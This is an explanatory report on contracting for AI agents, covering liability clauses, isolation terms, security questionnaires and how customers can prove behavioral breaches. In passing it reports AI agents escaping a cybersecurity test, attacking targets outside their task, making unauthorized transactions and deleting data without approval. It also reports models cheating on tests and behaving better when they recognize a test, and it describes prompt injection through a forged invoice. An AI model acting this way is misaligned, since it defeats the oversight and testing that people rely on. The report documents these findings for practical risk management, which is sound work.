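Vendors resist a duty to repair damage more than any of these. "Suppliers are not going to take liability for output yet," according to ThoughtRiver. Under its compromise, the vendor promises to follow quality controls specified in the contract instead of promising results, and is liable for direct loss, up to the cap, if it skips them. The vendor owes nothing for errors the customer would have caught by doing the checks in the documentation.

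New England Biz Law Update's *AI contracting pitfalls in-house counsel can’t afford to miss* suggests asking the vendor for help limiting the harm, support in lawsuits and notices to the people affected. If the vendor won't give an indemnity, the article suggests settling for liability of one to two times the contract's value. On a $60,000 contract, that would cover at most $120,000 of a $400,000 fraud. Engineers can make repair cheaper by holding each payment for a day, so that someone can still cancel it.

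### One clause, weak and strong

The furniture maker's vendor might offer this:

> "Vendor will use commercially reasonable efforts to ensure that the Agent pays invoices accurately. Vendor may update the Agent at any time. Customer is responsible for reviewing the Agent's payments. Service credits are Customer's sole remedy for any error."

A customer with bargaining power might get this instead:

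> "The Agent will pay only bank accounts on the Approved List, which only Customer may edit. It will not pay more than $5,000 on an invoice until a named employee of Customer approves. Each month it will match at least 99% of invoices to the correct purchase order, as measured under Schedule 1. If it falls short, Vendor will restore that level within 30 days, or Customer may end the contract and receive a refund. Vendor will record each payment, the model version and the check that allowed it, and will give Customer the records on request. Vendor will give 30 days' notice of any model change and will first run the new version in shadow mode on Customer's invoices. Customer may stop the Agent at any time and owes no fees while it is off. If the Agent pays an account that is not on the Approved List, Vendor will reimburse any sum that cannot be recovered, up to $500,000, despite any lower cap.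 Vendor owes no reimbursement if Customer had switched off the account check."

The weak version promises only effort, whereas under the strong version one payment to an unlisted account is a breach. The strong version also refers to bank accounts instead of suppliers, so a breach depends only on whether the account number is on the list. The forged invoice carried a real supplier's name, and if the promise were to pay only approved suppliers, the parties could argue about whom the agent had paid.

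Both versions call for the customer to review payments, but only the strong one holds the money until that review is done. The word "accurately" gives a court little to measure, while the 99 percent figure comes with a method, a deadline and a way to exit. Without the records, the customer would have to rely on the vendor for evidence to use against it. Notice and shadow mode let the furniture maker find a fault before the new version handles money, and the right to stop limits the loss if it finds the fault later.

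The versions differ most in their remedies. A service credit might return a few hundred dollars. The strong version names the loss it covers, so the parties don't have to argue about whether a misdirected payment is consequential loss. It also sets a separate liability limit above the usual twelve months' fees. Its last sentence protects the vendor if the customer disables the safeguard, so the vendor is more likely to sign, though probably still at a higher price.

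### What customers actually sign

Nobody appears to have published a count of customers who obtain terms like the strong version. The most direct account comes from Shelkey (2026), who leads Morgan Lewis's technology contracts practice. In *Negotiating AI Provisions in Commercial and Technology Contracts*, he reports seeing more deals with performance benchmarks, accuracy thresholds and duties to fix poor output. He also says that vendors are resisting some of these terms and that the balance is shifting slowly, at least where AI performs critical tasks. He gives no figures, and a large law firm's clients are not typical customers.

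Other signs suggest that such terms are still uncommon. ThoughtRiver lists accuracy warranties among the provisions that are still contested. Bridge and colleagues put accuracy and version pinning under "Possible Future Issues" and left the schedule that should define the tasks, test data and methods of measurement blank. If lawyers at companies of that size had signed many such schedules, they would presumably have had one to adapt. Bloomberg Law's search of filed agreements and Mack's count of warranties also suggest this, but neither measures how often customers obtain approval limits, logs or a right to stop an agent.

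### Guarantees that vendors offer unasked

Some vendors advertise promises about performance to win customers. Intercom, a customer-service software company since renamed Fin after its AI agent, makes one of the most generous. Fin pays $1 million to a customer in its "Success Program" if the agent resolves less than 65 percent of conversations. To qualify, a customer must apply, have more than 250,000 conversations a month, be in North America or Europe, use Intercom's or Zendesk's help desk software, and not have taken part in Fin's other promotions.

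The company is unlikely to pay often. It reports that Fin resolves 76 percent of conversations on average, and it chose 65 percent because it found in its own studies that human agents resolve that share. At the list price of $0.99 per resolution, the smallest eligible customer would pay about $161,000 a month at a 65 percent rate, so the payout is about six months' fees. That is less than many liability caps allow, but the customer does not have to prove a loss. Fin's public description does not include the period over which the company measures the rate.

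A separate offer refunds up to $1 million to any new customer who is dissatisfied within 90 days. Intercom's *Fin Guarantee* (2025) limits the refund to what the customer has spent on Fin and requires at least 250 paid conversations. A customer would need about a million paid resolutions in 90 days to reach the maximum, and one that stopped at 250 conversations would get back less than $250 in resolution fees. Intercom may withdraw the offer at any time. The company may also change, since Salesforce announced plans in June 2026 to buy it (Hale, 2026, *Salesforce snaps up customer service software giant Fin for $3.6bn*).

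Both the 65 percent guarantee and Fin's price depend on what counts as a resolution. Fin counts one if the customer confirms that the answer helped, or if 24 hours pass after an answer without a request for more help. A frustrated customer who leaves counts as a resolution, although Fin cancels the charge if that customer returns to the same conversation. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable because its chatbot wrongly told a traveler that he could claim a bereavement fare after buying his ticket. He believed the answer and bought the ticket, so Fin's definition would probably have counted that conversation as resolved.

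More AI companies are charging by result. Rike and Buchanan (2026), in *Outcome Unit Gross Margin Is the Test of Outcome-Based AI Pricing*, cite a survey in which 23 percent of companies building AI products charged by outcome, up from 18 percent six months earlier. They also report that Intercom set its price at $0.99 per resolution when it expected each one to cost $1.21. Zendesk, a rival, announced a similar model in November 2026. According to AIFind's *Zendesk Outcome AI* (2026), Zendesk itself evaluates the outcomes it bills for.

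Charging per resolution affects what a vendor works on. According to Stripe, an Intercom executive said the whole company now concentrates on raising resolution rates. But when a resolution fails, the vendor loses only its 99-cent fee, however much the failure costs the customer. A vendor that charged for each invoice its agent paid would earn its fee even if the invoice was forged.

### The company in the middle

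Intercom builds its AI agent, Fin, partly on other companies' models. Under its terms for AI products, Intercom gives no warranty or indemnity for output and tells customers not to rely on it without checking. Customers must also follow OpenAI's or Microsoft's policies, depending on where their data is hosted. The same terms exclude AI products from any service level agreement. Intercom's *Service Level Agreement* does cover Fin, but it counts the agent as available whenever Fin can generate text, whether or not the text is right.

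The company can offer $1 million on its resolution rate because an average over hundreds of thousands of conversations is fairly predictable, and its engineers can influence that average. In Anthropic's account of the product, an Intercom scientist describes testing every change against the version already in use. The company offers nothing on any single answer because one wrong answer, such as one about a safety recall, is much harder to predict and its cost has no obvious limit.

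Smaller vendors face the same gap, but they don't have millions of conversations to average over. Mayer Brown reports that integrators, the firms that assemble agents from other companies' tools, resist guaranteeing tools they don't control. They prefer to describe each tool as a recommendation that the customer accepted. National Law Review sides with the customer, arguing that a vendor chose its components and should answer for them. Mayer Brown itself says that responsibility should follow control. An integrator may still have to provide monitoring and a fallback, even if the contract excuses it when a model fails.

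Under the strong clause, the invoice agent's vendor could owe the furniture maker $400,000 and recover nothing from a model company that sold its model "as is". The vendor can reduce that risk by writing the account check itself, outside the model, so that keeping the promise doesn't depend on the model. The 99 percent matching rate does depend on the model, so the clause offers only a repair or the right to end the contract if the agent misses it. Pinning is even harder to promise, because the vendor can keep a version for twelve months only if the model company keeps running it, and a vendor that rents the model by clicking "I agree" may have no such commitment from the model company.

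## What do security questionnaires and data terms say about isolation?

The strong clause limits which bank accounts the invoice agent can pay. It doesn't cover who else can see the furniture maker's invoices, or what the agent could reach if a forged document misled it. Customers address those risks through isolation promises, in which the vendor agrees to keep data, or a running AI system, apart from other customers, networks or systems. These promises often first appear in the vendor's answers to a customer's security questionnaire. Whether those answers bind the vendor depends on the contract.

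### Three things called isolation

Vendors use the word "isolation" for three different protections. The sample lines are again inventions for the invoice agent.

| Protection | What it keeps apart | Where a customer would look for it | Sample line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data separation | One customer's data from other customers and from model training | Standard terms, data processing agreement, AI addendum | "Vendor will not use Customer's invoices to train any model." |
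| Agent confinement | A running agent from files, networks and passwords it does not need | Security schedule, or the list of what the agent may do | "The Agent can read the Approved List but cannot edit it." |
| Test containment | A system the vendor is still testing from outside networks and live data | A negotiated security term, or a general duty to protect customer data | "Vendor will not connect a model under test to any network that holds Customer Data." |

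A vendor can provide one of these three protections without the others. It might store each customer's invoices in a separate database but give the agent a password that also opens the payroll files. A salesperson who calls a product "fully isolated" could mean any one of them.

### The main questionnaires

State of AI, a consultant's research site, names three families of questionnaire that large customers use for AI products, including one from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. The alliance's general questionnaire for cloud services, the CAIQ, has about 250 questions that a vendor answers with yes, no or not applicable, according to Trust Atlas' *CSA STAR*, an online explainer. Vendors can publish their answers free in the alliance's public registry. The current AI version is the alliance's *AI Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (AI-CAIQ) v1.1* (2026). According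 to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* (2026), the questionnaire accompanies 247 controls, which the alliance has matched to other frameworks, including AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents.

Shared Assessments, a body for people who manage supplier risk, publishes the SIG questionnaire. Universities have their own, HECVAT, which volunteers from colleges and companies maintain with EDUCAUSE, a higher education technology association.

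| Questionnaire | Main users | Number of questions | AI content |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAIQ | Customers of cloud services | About 250 | A separate AI version with 320 questions |
| SIG, 2026 edition | Banks, health care companies, other large companies | 128, 627 or 1,936, depending on the version | A section on AI governance, from data collection to monitoring |
| HECVAT 4 | Universities | 321 | 32 questions, for vendors that use AI or plan to within 12 months |

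Some of the AI questions concern the vendor's paperwork more than its product. For example, the Cloud Security Alliance cites this question from the AI version of its questionnaire, "Are audit policies reviewed annually?" A vendor could truthfully answer yes even if its agent pays forged invoices.

HECVAT's questions relate more closely to AI behavior. SaltyCloud, which sells software for managing the questionnaire, published a guide to it, *HECVAT 4.0* (2025). The guide lists AI topics including whether the vendor can switch AI features off quickly, whether a person controls sensitive actions, and what stops the AI from setting off a chain of other tools. A vendor that answers no must explain what it does instead, and one that answers yes should also give details.

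In an answer to a security questionnaire, the details matter more than a yes. Purdue University's *AI Use Case Vendor Questionnaire* (2026) gives vendors an example of a weak answer and a strong one. In the weak answer, a tool "uses advanced AI to draft responses, but a human always reviews them". The strong answer names the product, the task, the place where the data is stored and the team that can see it, and adds, "No data leaves the institutional boundary during processing." Purdue is right that it could check the strong answer, but that answer leaves out the human reviewer, the only control on the AI's output that either answer mentioned. A vendor that copied it would make a firm statement about data but say nothing about the AI's behavior.

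### Keeping data apart and out of training

A language model does not normally carry information from one customer's request into another's. Data is more likely to pass between customers through the software around the model, such as a shared search index, a log, or a cache (a temporary store of recent text that saves computing time). It can also pass between them through training, because a model sometimes repeats text from its training data.

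Questionnaires cover both routes. The University of Memphis' *Vendor Security Privacy Review Template* asks vendors to describe "Segregation/isolation controls for multi-tenant environments", meaning systems that several customers share. One HECVAT question concerns AI services that also process other organizations' data. HECVAT Pro's *Shared AI Services and Your Data*, an unofficial guide, warns that a vendor may advertise private processing while sending the data to a shared service in the background. The invoice agent's vendor may well do this, since it rents its model. Sharing a model isn't necessarily unsafe, but the furniture maker should know about the sharing before paying extra for a "private" system.

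Risk Ledger, which runs a supplier security network, asks vendors *Is client data and information (e.g. prompts) used to train AI models?* It tells them to answer yes even if the data trains an outside company's model that they use to provide the service. Without that instruction, the invoice agent's vendor could answer no because it trains no models itself, even if the company behind the model trained on every invoice.

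Whether a vendor trains on a customer's data often depends on the vendor's default terms, which apply unless the customer negotiates different ones. UpGuard, which sells vendor-risk software, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to read companies' privacy notices. About 40 percent of the companies used AI in ways that might involve personal data, and about 20 percent of those, or roughly one in twelve of all the companies, trained on user input by default. GPT-4o may have misread some notices, and a negotiated contract can be stricter than a public notice.

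No-training promises also have exceptions. The *LW AI Security FAQ* from Lucidworks, a search software company, rules out training on client content unless both sides agree. If a client chooses to train its own model, only that client can use it, and Lucidworks destroys the training data afterwards unless the parties specify otherwise. The exception is sensible, since some customers want a model tailored to their products. The contract should state who can agree on the customer's behalf, so that a junior employee can't agree by ticking a box on a settings page.

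A vendor that never trains on invoices may still keep them for years, and a thief who breaks in could steal them. Vendors may have reasons to keep some data, such as investigating misuse or providing the action logs that customers demand. The furniture maker's strong clause requires a record of each payment. The furniture maker could keep those records for several years and still have the vendor delete the invoices after 90 days, if the contract treats the two separately.

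Data is hard to delete from an AI product because the product makes copies of it. SaltyCloud's list of HECVAT topics includes removing sensitive data from training sets, the agent's memory, and vector stores, which are databases that a model searches for relevant text. If the vendor has already trained a model on an invoice, deleting the file does not remove what the model learned from it, so a promise not to train on data is easier to keep than a promise to undo the training.

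Smaller vendors often make promises about services they don't control. HelioCampus sells assessment software to universities, and its *AI Frequently Asked Questions* assures customers that OpenAI's service neither stores their data nor trains on it. If OpenAI's terms allowed it to keep the data for a few weeks, a university might have a claim against HelioCampus, which might have none against OpenAI.

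### Confining a running agent

Language models do not reliably distinguish instructions from data. In an attack known as prompt injection, a fraudster could hide a line in an invoice telling an agent to add a new account to a list of approved accounts. If the agent's password only lets it read the list, it cannot add the account even if the model follows the hidden instruction.

The Cloud Security Alliance advises that when a model runs code, it should do so in a sandbox, a sealed environment on the computer, with no outbound network connection and no ability to change files unless the task requires it. The sandbox should also limit memory and cap running time, for instance at 30 seconds.

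The alliance's controls apply the same idea to agents. One reads, in full, "Establish security boundaries for agents." The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) explains how to do this. Companies should set each agent's limits according to its role and the sensitivity of the data, apply the same rules in testing as in live use, and hire people to try to break through. They can also plant decoys, such as a fake password file, that set off an alarm when an agent opens them.

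HECVAT has a question on whether the AI starts with minimal permissions. HECVAT Pro's *Default AI Permission Restrictions* compares this to giving a new employee a visitor badge instead of the master keys. It lists the question as critical, with a weight of 10, compared with 5 for the question on shared AI services. A vendor therefore loses more points for giving an agent too much access than for running several customers through one model, which seems right for an agent that moves money.

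Confinement doesn't stop an agent from doing damage with access it is supposed to have, as happened with the forged invoice, where the agent's job was to read invoices and send payments. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) separates access control, which covers the data a system can reach, from action control, which covers what it may infer, which tools it may use and what it may do at the moment it acts. The furniture maker needs both access control, such as a read-only password for the approved list, and action control, such as checking each bank account against that list before paying.

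It also needs to know who is responsible for each. If the agent runs on the vendor's servers, the vendor can confine it and can reasonably promise to do so. If the agent runs on the furniture maker's computers, or uses passwords the furniture maker issued, the customer is responsible for much of the work of confining it, as OpenAI's terms for agents already provide. A useful security schedule lists every password the agent holds, who issued it and what it gives access to.

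### Containing systems under test

According to the evaluator METR, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. Test containment is supposed to prevent such escapes.

Customer contracts mainly cover the service the customer buys, which does not include a model still under test. A general promise to protect customer data still offers some protection. If an agent under test got into the furniture maker's invoices, the vendor would have broken any unconditional promise to keep them confidential, whatever the agent was doing there. If the vendor had promised only reasonable security, the furniture maker would have to show that the test setup was careless.

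The Cloud Security Alliance's guidelines for model companies address isolation more directly, advising them to "isolate training and fine-tuning environments" and restrict outbound traffic. The stated purpose is to stop anyone from tampering with model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Restricting outbound traffic also makes it harder for a model to get out, but engineers worried about intruders will not necessarily close every route that a capable agent could use. For example, they may leave an outside connection open so that a test can download software.

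The guidelines are voluntary, so a vendor is bound by them only if a contract says so. The cloud companies that host such tests and the outside firms that help run them are probably best placed to insist on that requirement, since an escape could damage their own systems. A customer the size of the furniture maker could more realistically ask for prompt notice of any escape that might have reached its data.

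### What SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 42001 reports examine

Vendors often answer a questionnaire with an audit report. Anthropic's *Trust & Compliance Center*, for instance, offers SOC 2 Type II reports. A SOC 2 report is an accounting firm's opinion on a vendor's controls. It always covers security, and the vendor may add availability, confidentiality, privacy and processing integrity. A Type I report assesses the design of the controls on one date, while a Type II report also assesses whether they worked over several months. The auditor works largely from samples. To test whether the vendor removes former employees' access, the auditor might pick 25 people who left and check when the vendor closed their accounts.

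ISO/IEC 42001 is a 2023 international standard for how organizations manage AI. A certificate means that an outside auditor found that the company has a working system for setting AI policy, assigning responsibility, assessing risks and effects on people, and correcting its own procedures.

Neither document requires an auditor to send a thousand forged invoices through the agent and count how many it pays. A vendor can follow all its procedures and still release an agent that makes bad payments, because the vendor decides how many errors to accept. Processing integrity comes closest to covering behavior, since it concerns whether a system's processing is complete, accurate and authorized. But the vendor chooses whether to include it, and the auditor judges the system against the vendor's own objectives.

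These reports are more useful for isolation because an auditor can check who has permission to open a customer's files, whether the vendor deleted data on schedule and whether an agent's password is read-only. The customer still has to read the scope, because a general security report may not cover controls specific to AI. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* helps auditors determine whether an AI application implements the alliance's AI controls. A model company's report also does not cover the vendors that pay to use its model. State of AI lists "We inherit security from our model provider" as the most common way of deflecting a question. For the invoice agent, that reply would leave out the vendor's code, its database and every password the vendor gave the agent.

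### How an answer becomes binding

In another article, State of AI warns vendors that every overstated yes in a questionnaire "becomes a contract representation". Customers have less legal protection than that suggests.

The most reliable method is to attach the completed questionnaire to the contract and have the vendor warrant that the answers are true. A wrong answer is then a breach even if the vendor believed it, although the liability cap still applies. The wording should also cover the future, because an answer describes the vendor's practice on the day someone wrote it. Vendors object that they can't freeze their security for the length of a subscription, and they have a point, since old protections wear out. A fair compromise lets the vendor replace a control with one that protects the customer at least as well. The furniture maker might ask for this:

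> "Vendor's answers in Schedule 3 are accurate on the date of this Agreement, and Customer has relied on them. Vendor will not change a control described there unless the replacement is at least as protective, and will tell Customer before any answer becomes untrue."

If nobody attached the answers to the contract, the customer may still have a claim for misrepresentation. It must generally show that an answer was false, that it relied on the answer when it signed, and usually that it lost money as a result. It may then be able to cancel the contract or recover damages, depending on the country and whether the vendor was dishonest, careless or merely mistaken.

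A misrepresentation claim over a questionnaire answer can be worth more than a claim under the contract. In *BSkyB v EDS* (2010), an English court found that a technology supplier had won a contract by lying about how it had worked out its delivery schedule. The contract capped the supplier's liability at £30 million, but the cap did not apply to fraud, and the supplier settled for £318 million. Few questionnaire disputes will involve a provable lie, however. For example, an employee who ticks yes after asking the wrong colleague has been careless at most.

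An "entire agreement" clause can defeat either kind of claim. It states that the signed documents are the whole agreement and replace anything the parties said earlier, so an unattached questionnaire is normally not part of the contract. English courts generally still allow a misrepresentation claim unless the clause clearly rules it out, so many contracts also have the customer confirm that it did not rely on any statement outside the contract. Courts in New York and Delaware often enforce such a confirmation between businesses if it is specific, even against a fraud claim. English courts ask whether the clause is reasonable and do not let a vendor escape liability for its own fraud. A furniture maker that collected 321 answers and then signed such a confirmation might have no claim based on any of them.

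Some customers already avoid relying on the questionnaire alone. In a 2021 *HECVAT* thread on the Educause Security Discussion mailing list about vendors that refuse to complete the form, a university staff member wrote that the institution generally asks for data protection language in the contract even when it has a completed HECVAT.

### How far to trust the answers

Most wrong answers are probably not lies. According to IntuitionLabs' *AI Vendor Security Assessment*, the usual problem is that someone answers in good faith about the vendor's general product when the customer is buying something more specific. The *CSA STAR Level 1 Self-Assessment Guide*, from the consultancy TIMEWELL, says vendors may also be tempted to tick yes for a control that is only partly in place. It recommends answering "Partial" with a completion date instead, and adds that false statements can get a vendor removed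 from the Cloud Security Alliance's registry.

Answers also go out of date. Universities used to share completed HECVATs through a central index, but EDUCAUSE's *HECVAT FAQs for Higher Education* explains that many had become outdated, and the index closed in July 2025. A newer problem is that software writes some of the answers. Aguardic, which sells tools for controlling AI systems, offers to draft a vendor's responses, which it says describe controls that "become live once your workspace is set up". A vendor that sent the draft before finishing setup would be describing protections it did not yet have.

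These accounts come largely from companies that sell questionnaire software, consulting or other security services. They explain how answers go wrong, but not how often. To measure that, researchers would have to compare completed questionnaires with independent tests of the same vendors' systems.

The main defense of questionnaires is that they screen out the worst vendors. The university employee on the mailing list treated a refusal to complete one as a red flag, and found that the vendors who refused were usually new to the market, or new to universities and without a mature security program. One vendor scored its own answers and sent the result as a PDF. A customer can learn something from such responses before handing over any data.

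Security questionnaires screen out bad vendors only if those vendors find the questions harder to answer than good vendors do. A vendor risks nothing by falsely answering yes if the answers never enter the contract and nobody asks for evidence. Attaching the answers to the contract makes a false yes riskier, so it can lead to more accurate answers even if the customer never sues.

Questionnaires can also prompt a vendor to check itself. A vendor asked whether it can switch off the invoice agent quickly has to find out, and if it can't, the sales team has a reason to ask the engineers for a switch. A vendor that lets software draft its answers may never notice the gap. State of AI reports that most AI vendors cannot properly answer questions about where their training data came from, how they defend against prompt injection and how they manage new model versions. It gives no sample for this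 claim, and its author advises companies on such matters. If the claim is roughly right, the questionnaires are revealing work that vendors have not done.

State of AI estimates that a vendor spends 20 to 40 hours on each questionnaire, while IntuitionLabs estimates 5 to 15. IntuitionLabs argues that a longer questionnaire does not give a customer more assurance, and that one line naming the vendor's model supplier and citing the contract clause on training is more informative than two hundred yes-or-no answers. The furniture maker has no security department to read 1,936 answers, so a short list of questions, with the answers attached to the contract, would probably be a better use of its time and its vendors' time.

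## How can a customer prove that a behavioral promise was broken?

When an online service goes down, the customer can usually prove it. A monitoring tool contacts the service every minute and records each failure to respond, and the contract sets a limit on downtime. A claim about an AI system's behavior can be just as easy to prove if a single event breaks the promise. If the furniture maker's agent pays an account that isn't on the approved list, the bank statement and that day's list prove the breach. The promise to match 99 percent of invoices correctly is harder to enforce because it allows some errors, so one bad match doesn't prove a breach.

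### Why behavior is harder to prove than downtime

The two sides first need to agree on what counts as an error. Suppose the agent can't match a smudged invoice and sends it to a clerk. The vendor will call that caution, while the furniture maker may call it a failure. Professional testers also have to decide how to score such cases. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* describes how Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 passed some requests to an older model. The testing firm Vals AI published one set of scores that included the older model's answers and another that counted every refusal as a failure. A second firm, Artificial Analysis, recorded such handovers on about 8 percent of its tasks. If those counted as failures, a vendor that promised 95 percent accuracy on the same tasks would break its promise even if the model got everything else right.

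Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the furniture maker may run the same invoice again and get a correct match. The vendor may also have changed the model in the meantime. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on a model released that September, notes that its figures for older models may come from later versions than the ones launched. The product name in a contract therefore may not identify the system that made the mistake.

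The hardest problem is often joint causation, because the customer's own instructions and settings help produce the result. OpenAI tested its models in simulated workplaces designed to provoke mistakes. Its GPT-5.6 Sol model had an unauthorized transaction rate of 38.0 percent, which fell to 7.4 percent when the model had OpenAI's standard instructions on when to ask for approval. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found a proportionally larger effect in simulated security exercises with GPT-6 Astra. The model attacked targets outside its task in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out.

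If a customer left out that instruction, the vendor could argue that the omission caused about 97 percent of the failures. The customer could reply that an agent sold as staying within its task shouldn't need the instruction. They would be disagreeing about whose job it was to write the instruction, which more testing would not resolve.

### What a clean test proves

Suppose the furniture maker tests the agent on 3,000 invoices before accepting it, and the agent makes no wrong payments. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent tests all succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5 percent and solving for *p* gives about 3/*n*, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate. For 3,000 tests without a failure, the bound is 0.1 percent, or 1,000 failures per million actions. The true rate may be far lower, but the customer would need three million tests without a failure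 to bring the bound down to one in a million.

A test of 3,000 tasks can miss a rare failure. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra and used a monitoring model to look for misconduct. The monitor flagged 34 cases, or 0.063 percent, as serious, a category that includes deleting stored data without approval. At that rate, such a test would find no serious case about 15 percent of the time.

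An acceptance test can expose a bad agent, but it can't confirm a promise that something will never happen. If ordinary software enforces the promise, as with the account check, an engineer may learn more by reading the code than by running 3,000 test payments.

### What nine errors in 500 prove

Suppose the vendor has promised an error rate of at most 1 percent. The furniture maker checks 500 invoices, chosen at random from a much larger number, and finds nine errors, or 1.8 percent. An agent with a true error rate of exactly 1 percent would average five errors in 500, but it would make nine or more about 7 percent of the time.

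Many researchers would not call that result statistically significant, because they use a threshold of 5 percent. It may still be enough in a civil court, where the customer has to show that a breach is more likely than not. The 7 percent figure is the chance of such a bad sample if the agent only just met the promise, so it does not mean that there is a 93 percent chance of a breach. The court wants to know how likely a breach is given the sample, and that also depends on how likely a breach seemed before anyone checked the invoices.

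A simplified case shows how much the judge's starting view matters. If the true error rate is either 1 percent, which keeps the promise, or 1.8 percent, which breaks it, nine errors in 500 are about 3.7 times as likely at the higher rate. A judge who started out undecided would then put the chance of a breach at 79 percent, and the customer would win. A judge who started out thinking it four times as likely that the vendor kept its promise would put the chance at 48 percent, and the customer would narrowly lose. Both results are favorable to the customer because the calculation uses 1.8 percent, the rate that best fits the sample.

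A larger sample gives much stronger evidence. If the furniture maker checked 2,000 invoices and again found errors in 1.8 percent, the 7 percent figure would drop below 0.1 percent. But at five minutes an invoice, the check would take 167 hours instead of 42.

The customer has to choose its sample fairly. If it checks 500 invoices every month, an agent with a true error rate of 1 percent will have at least one month with 9 or more errors in more than half of all years. A customer that complains only about that month would be presenting an error rate of at least 1.8 percent, nearly twice the true rate.

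A contract can avoid the sampling problem by promising a result for each month instead of an underlying rate. If the furniture maker receives 500 invoices in a month and checks them all, nine errors break a promise of 99 percent accuracy. The vendor then bears the risk of an unlucky month. An agent with a true error rate of 1 percent would miss that target in about 38 percent of months, so a cautious vendor would want a true error rate closer to half a percent before signing.

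### Related errors and unrepresentative samples

These calculations assume that the tests are independent. Suppose the 3,000 test invoices come from 30 suppliers, each with its own layout. If the agent handles all invoices with the same layout in the same way, the furniture maker has in effect run only 30 tests, and the upper bound on the failure rate is about 10 percent instead of 0.1 percent. Nine errors on one timber supplier's redesigned invoice may also have a single cause. Each error still costs the furniture maker money, but together they are weak evidence of how the agent handles other suppliers' invoices.

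The sample must also resemble real use. A random batch of old invoices contains few forgeries, so it understates the risk from a fraudster who can keep sending new ones until the agent pays. A deliberately difficult test overstates how often the agent fails in ordinary use, and OpenAI warns that error rates on its hardest tests do not represent such use.

An average can also hide where the errors fall. In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) used 168,550 student records from an Ontario college to simulate a college that buys software to predict which students may drop out but cannot inspect or change the model. They tried six ways of adjusting the predictions to treat groups of students more equally. The adjustments moved errors between groups without consistently reducing the disparities, so a college's dashboard could improve while some students fared no better. Similarly,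 an invoice agent could match 99 percent of invoices overall but fail on most of those from the smallest suppliers. A separate target for small suppliers would expose this, but the furniture maker would need a separate sample of their invoices to check it.

### Models that recognize a test

An acceptance test is also a poor guide if the agent behaves differently when tested. Researchers call a model's ability to recognize a test "evaluation awareness." OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which the blogger Mowshowitz reviews in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this awareness than GPT-6 Astra, which already showed many. Apollo Research, an outside tester, found such signs in the written reasoning of 41 to 51 percent of its samples, depending on the reasoning setting. It concluded that the low rates of misbehavior in its tests were not substantial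 evidence about the model either way.

There is less evidence on how much this awareness of being tested changes behavior. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, took a task that tempts a model to cheat and added one line saying it was part of a benchmark measuring agent behavior. The line reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34 to 7 percent of runs, while the previous version's rate fell only from 57 to 53 percent. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it covers a single artificial task. Anthropic's own audit of another of its models, Mythos 5.2, linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43 percent of transcripts. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how far, or in which direction, this changed the model's behavior.

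A customer cannot correct its test results without such an estimate. If an agent misbehaved five times as often in real use as in tests, roughly the gap for Fable 5.2, then 3,000 clean tests would support an upper bound of 0.5 percent on its misbehavior rate in real use, instead of 0.1 percent. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studied 37 openly available models and recommends treating good behavior in tests as an optimistic upper bound. It also found that no single awareness score reliably predicts how safe a model will be in use.

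An agent's awareness of being tested probably matters more for promises about restraint than for promises about accuracy. An agent that recognizes a test might keep to a spending limit more carefully, but it won't read a smudged digit any better. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) offers some support for this distinction. It reports that signs that GPT-5.2 knew someone was testing its conduct were far more common in tests of conduct than in real use, and that none were found in tests of ability.

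More realistic tests can reduce a model's awareness that it is being tested. In the same study, tests that simulated real use brought three measures of this awareness to within 2.6 times their real-world rates. Anthropic also reduced awareness by rewriting test scenarios to be more plausible. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a check that a customer could request from its vendor. The developer compared how often its model mentioned being in a test during safety tests and during real use. A large gap suggests that the test is unrealistic. This check misses any awareness that the model doesn't put into words.

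It is safer to judge the agent on work it has already done. The furniture maker could hold each day's payments overnight and check a random sample before releasing them, so the agent would have no separate test to recognize.

### What the contract can do, and what it costs

An agreed test set settles in advance which cases count, what the right answers are and what counts as an error. A vendor's published scores are a poor substitute. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* that OpenAI changed several figures for GPT-6 Astra after announcing the model, in some cases to its advantage. But a good test set is expensive to build and maintain. Labeling 3,000 invoices at five minutes each takes 250 hours, and someone must update the set as suppliers and their invoices change.

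The customer also has to keep the test answers out of the model's training data. Endor Labs, a security company, tested Claude Fable 5 on 200 coding tasks and confirmed cheating on 38, almost entirely because the model had memorized published fixes. But the vendor needs to see the model's faults to fix them, so the two sides could share half the test questions and keep the other half secret to measure the result.

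A customer can rerun a disputed case if the contract fixes the version of both the model and its safeguards. The safeguards matter because they can change how the same model responds. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers several variants of one underlying model. In one misuse test, an early variant with some biological safety filters switched off rarely refused requests, while every variant with the full safeguards refused them.

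Keeping a customer on a fixed version costs the vendor money and deprives the customer of improvements. In OpenAI's workplace tests with the standard approval instructions, the rate of unauthorized transactions was 4.3 percent for GPT-6 Astra and 7.4 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. A customer that stayed on Sol to preserve evidence would have kept the worse agent. A better arrangement would be for the customer to update the live agent and the vendor to keep the old version available only for disputes.

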